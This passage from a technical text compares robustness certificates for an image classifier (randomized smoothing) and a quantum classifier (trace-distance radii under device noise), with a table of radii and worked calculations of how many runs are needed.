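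The second classifier sorts 16-pixel images into two classes. It uses amplitude encoding on four qubits and reads one qubit. On the device, 8,000 of 10,000 runs return A. Subtracting the sampling allowance of 0.019 leaves a guaranteed score of 0.781. The device's maker estimates that its noise is depolarising with p = 0.2.

All these radii accept a sampling risk of 0.1%:

| Classifier | Certificate | Knowledge needed besides the scores | Radius |
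|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Smoothing, Neyman–Pearson | Noise added by the user | 0.614 (ℓ₂) |
| Photographs | Smoothing, total variation | Noise added by the user | 0.510 (ℓ₂) |
| Photographs | Class-count with random labels, p = 0.5 | Noise added by the user | 0.148 (ℓ₂) |
| Quantum | Score bound for pure states | Attack uses pure states | 0.294 (trace distance) |
| Quantum | Half-margin rule | None | 0.281 (trace distance) |
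| Quantum | Half-margin rule with p | Type and strength of device noise | 0.352 (trace distance) |
| Quantum | Class-count | Type and strength of device noise | 0.111 (trace distance) |

The Neyman–Pearson certificate is the best choice for the photograph. It covers two brightness steps. To certify them, 200 noisy copies would be enough if 180 got label A, with a separate 100 copies used to choose the label. The certificate does not cover three steps, a distance of 0.65. More copies would not help, because even an exact score of 0.9 certifies only 0.641. When the system is in use, the owner has to return the majority label of the noisy copies, not the network's answer for the clean image.

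The largest radius in the table for the quantum classifier, 0.352, is also the least reliable. If p is really 0.1, the half-margin rule gives only 0.313. Without a trustworthy lower limit for p, the user should choose between 0.294 and 0.281. The 0.294 radius applies if an attacker changes the image once, before all the runs, and the device's encoding errors do not depend on the image. If the attacker may send different images in different runs, the average state is mixed, so the half-margin rule applies and the radius is 0.281. For an image with ℓ₂ norm 2, a trace distance of 0.294 allows an ℓ₂ change of about 0.59, or 0.15 in each of the 16 pixels.

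The number of runs depends on the protection required. Suppose an attacker can replace the input in up to 20% of the runs, so the trace distance is at most 0.2. The half-margin rule requires a guaranteed score just above 0.7. With an observed score of 0.8, about 350 runs are enough. If the scores may drift by 0.03 before the classifier is used, the user needs about 710 runs. The class-count certificate cannot cover this attack with any number of runs, because at p = 0.2 its radius is only 0.125, even with exact scores of 0.8 and 0.2.
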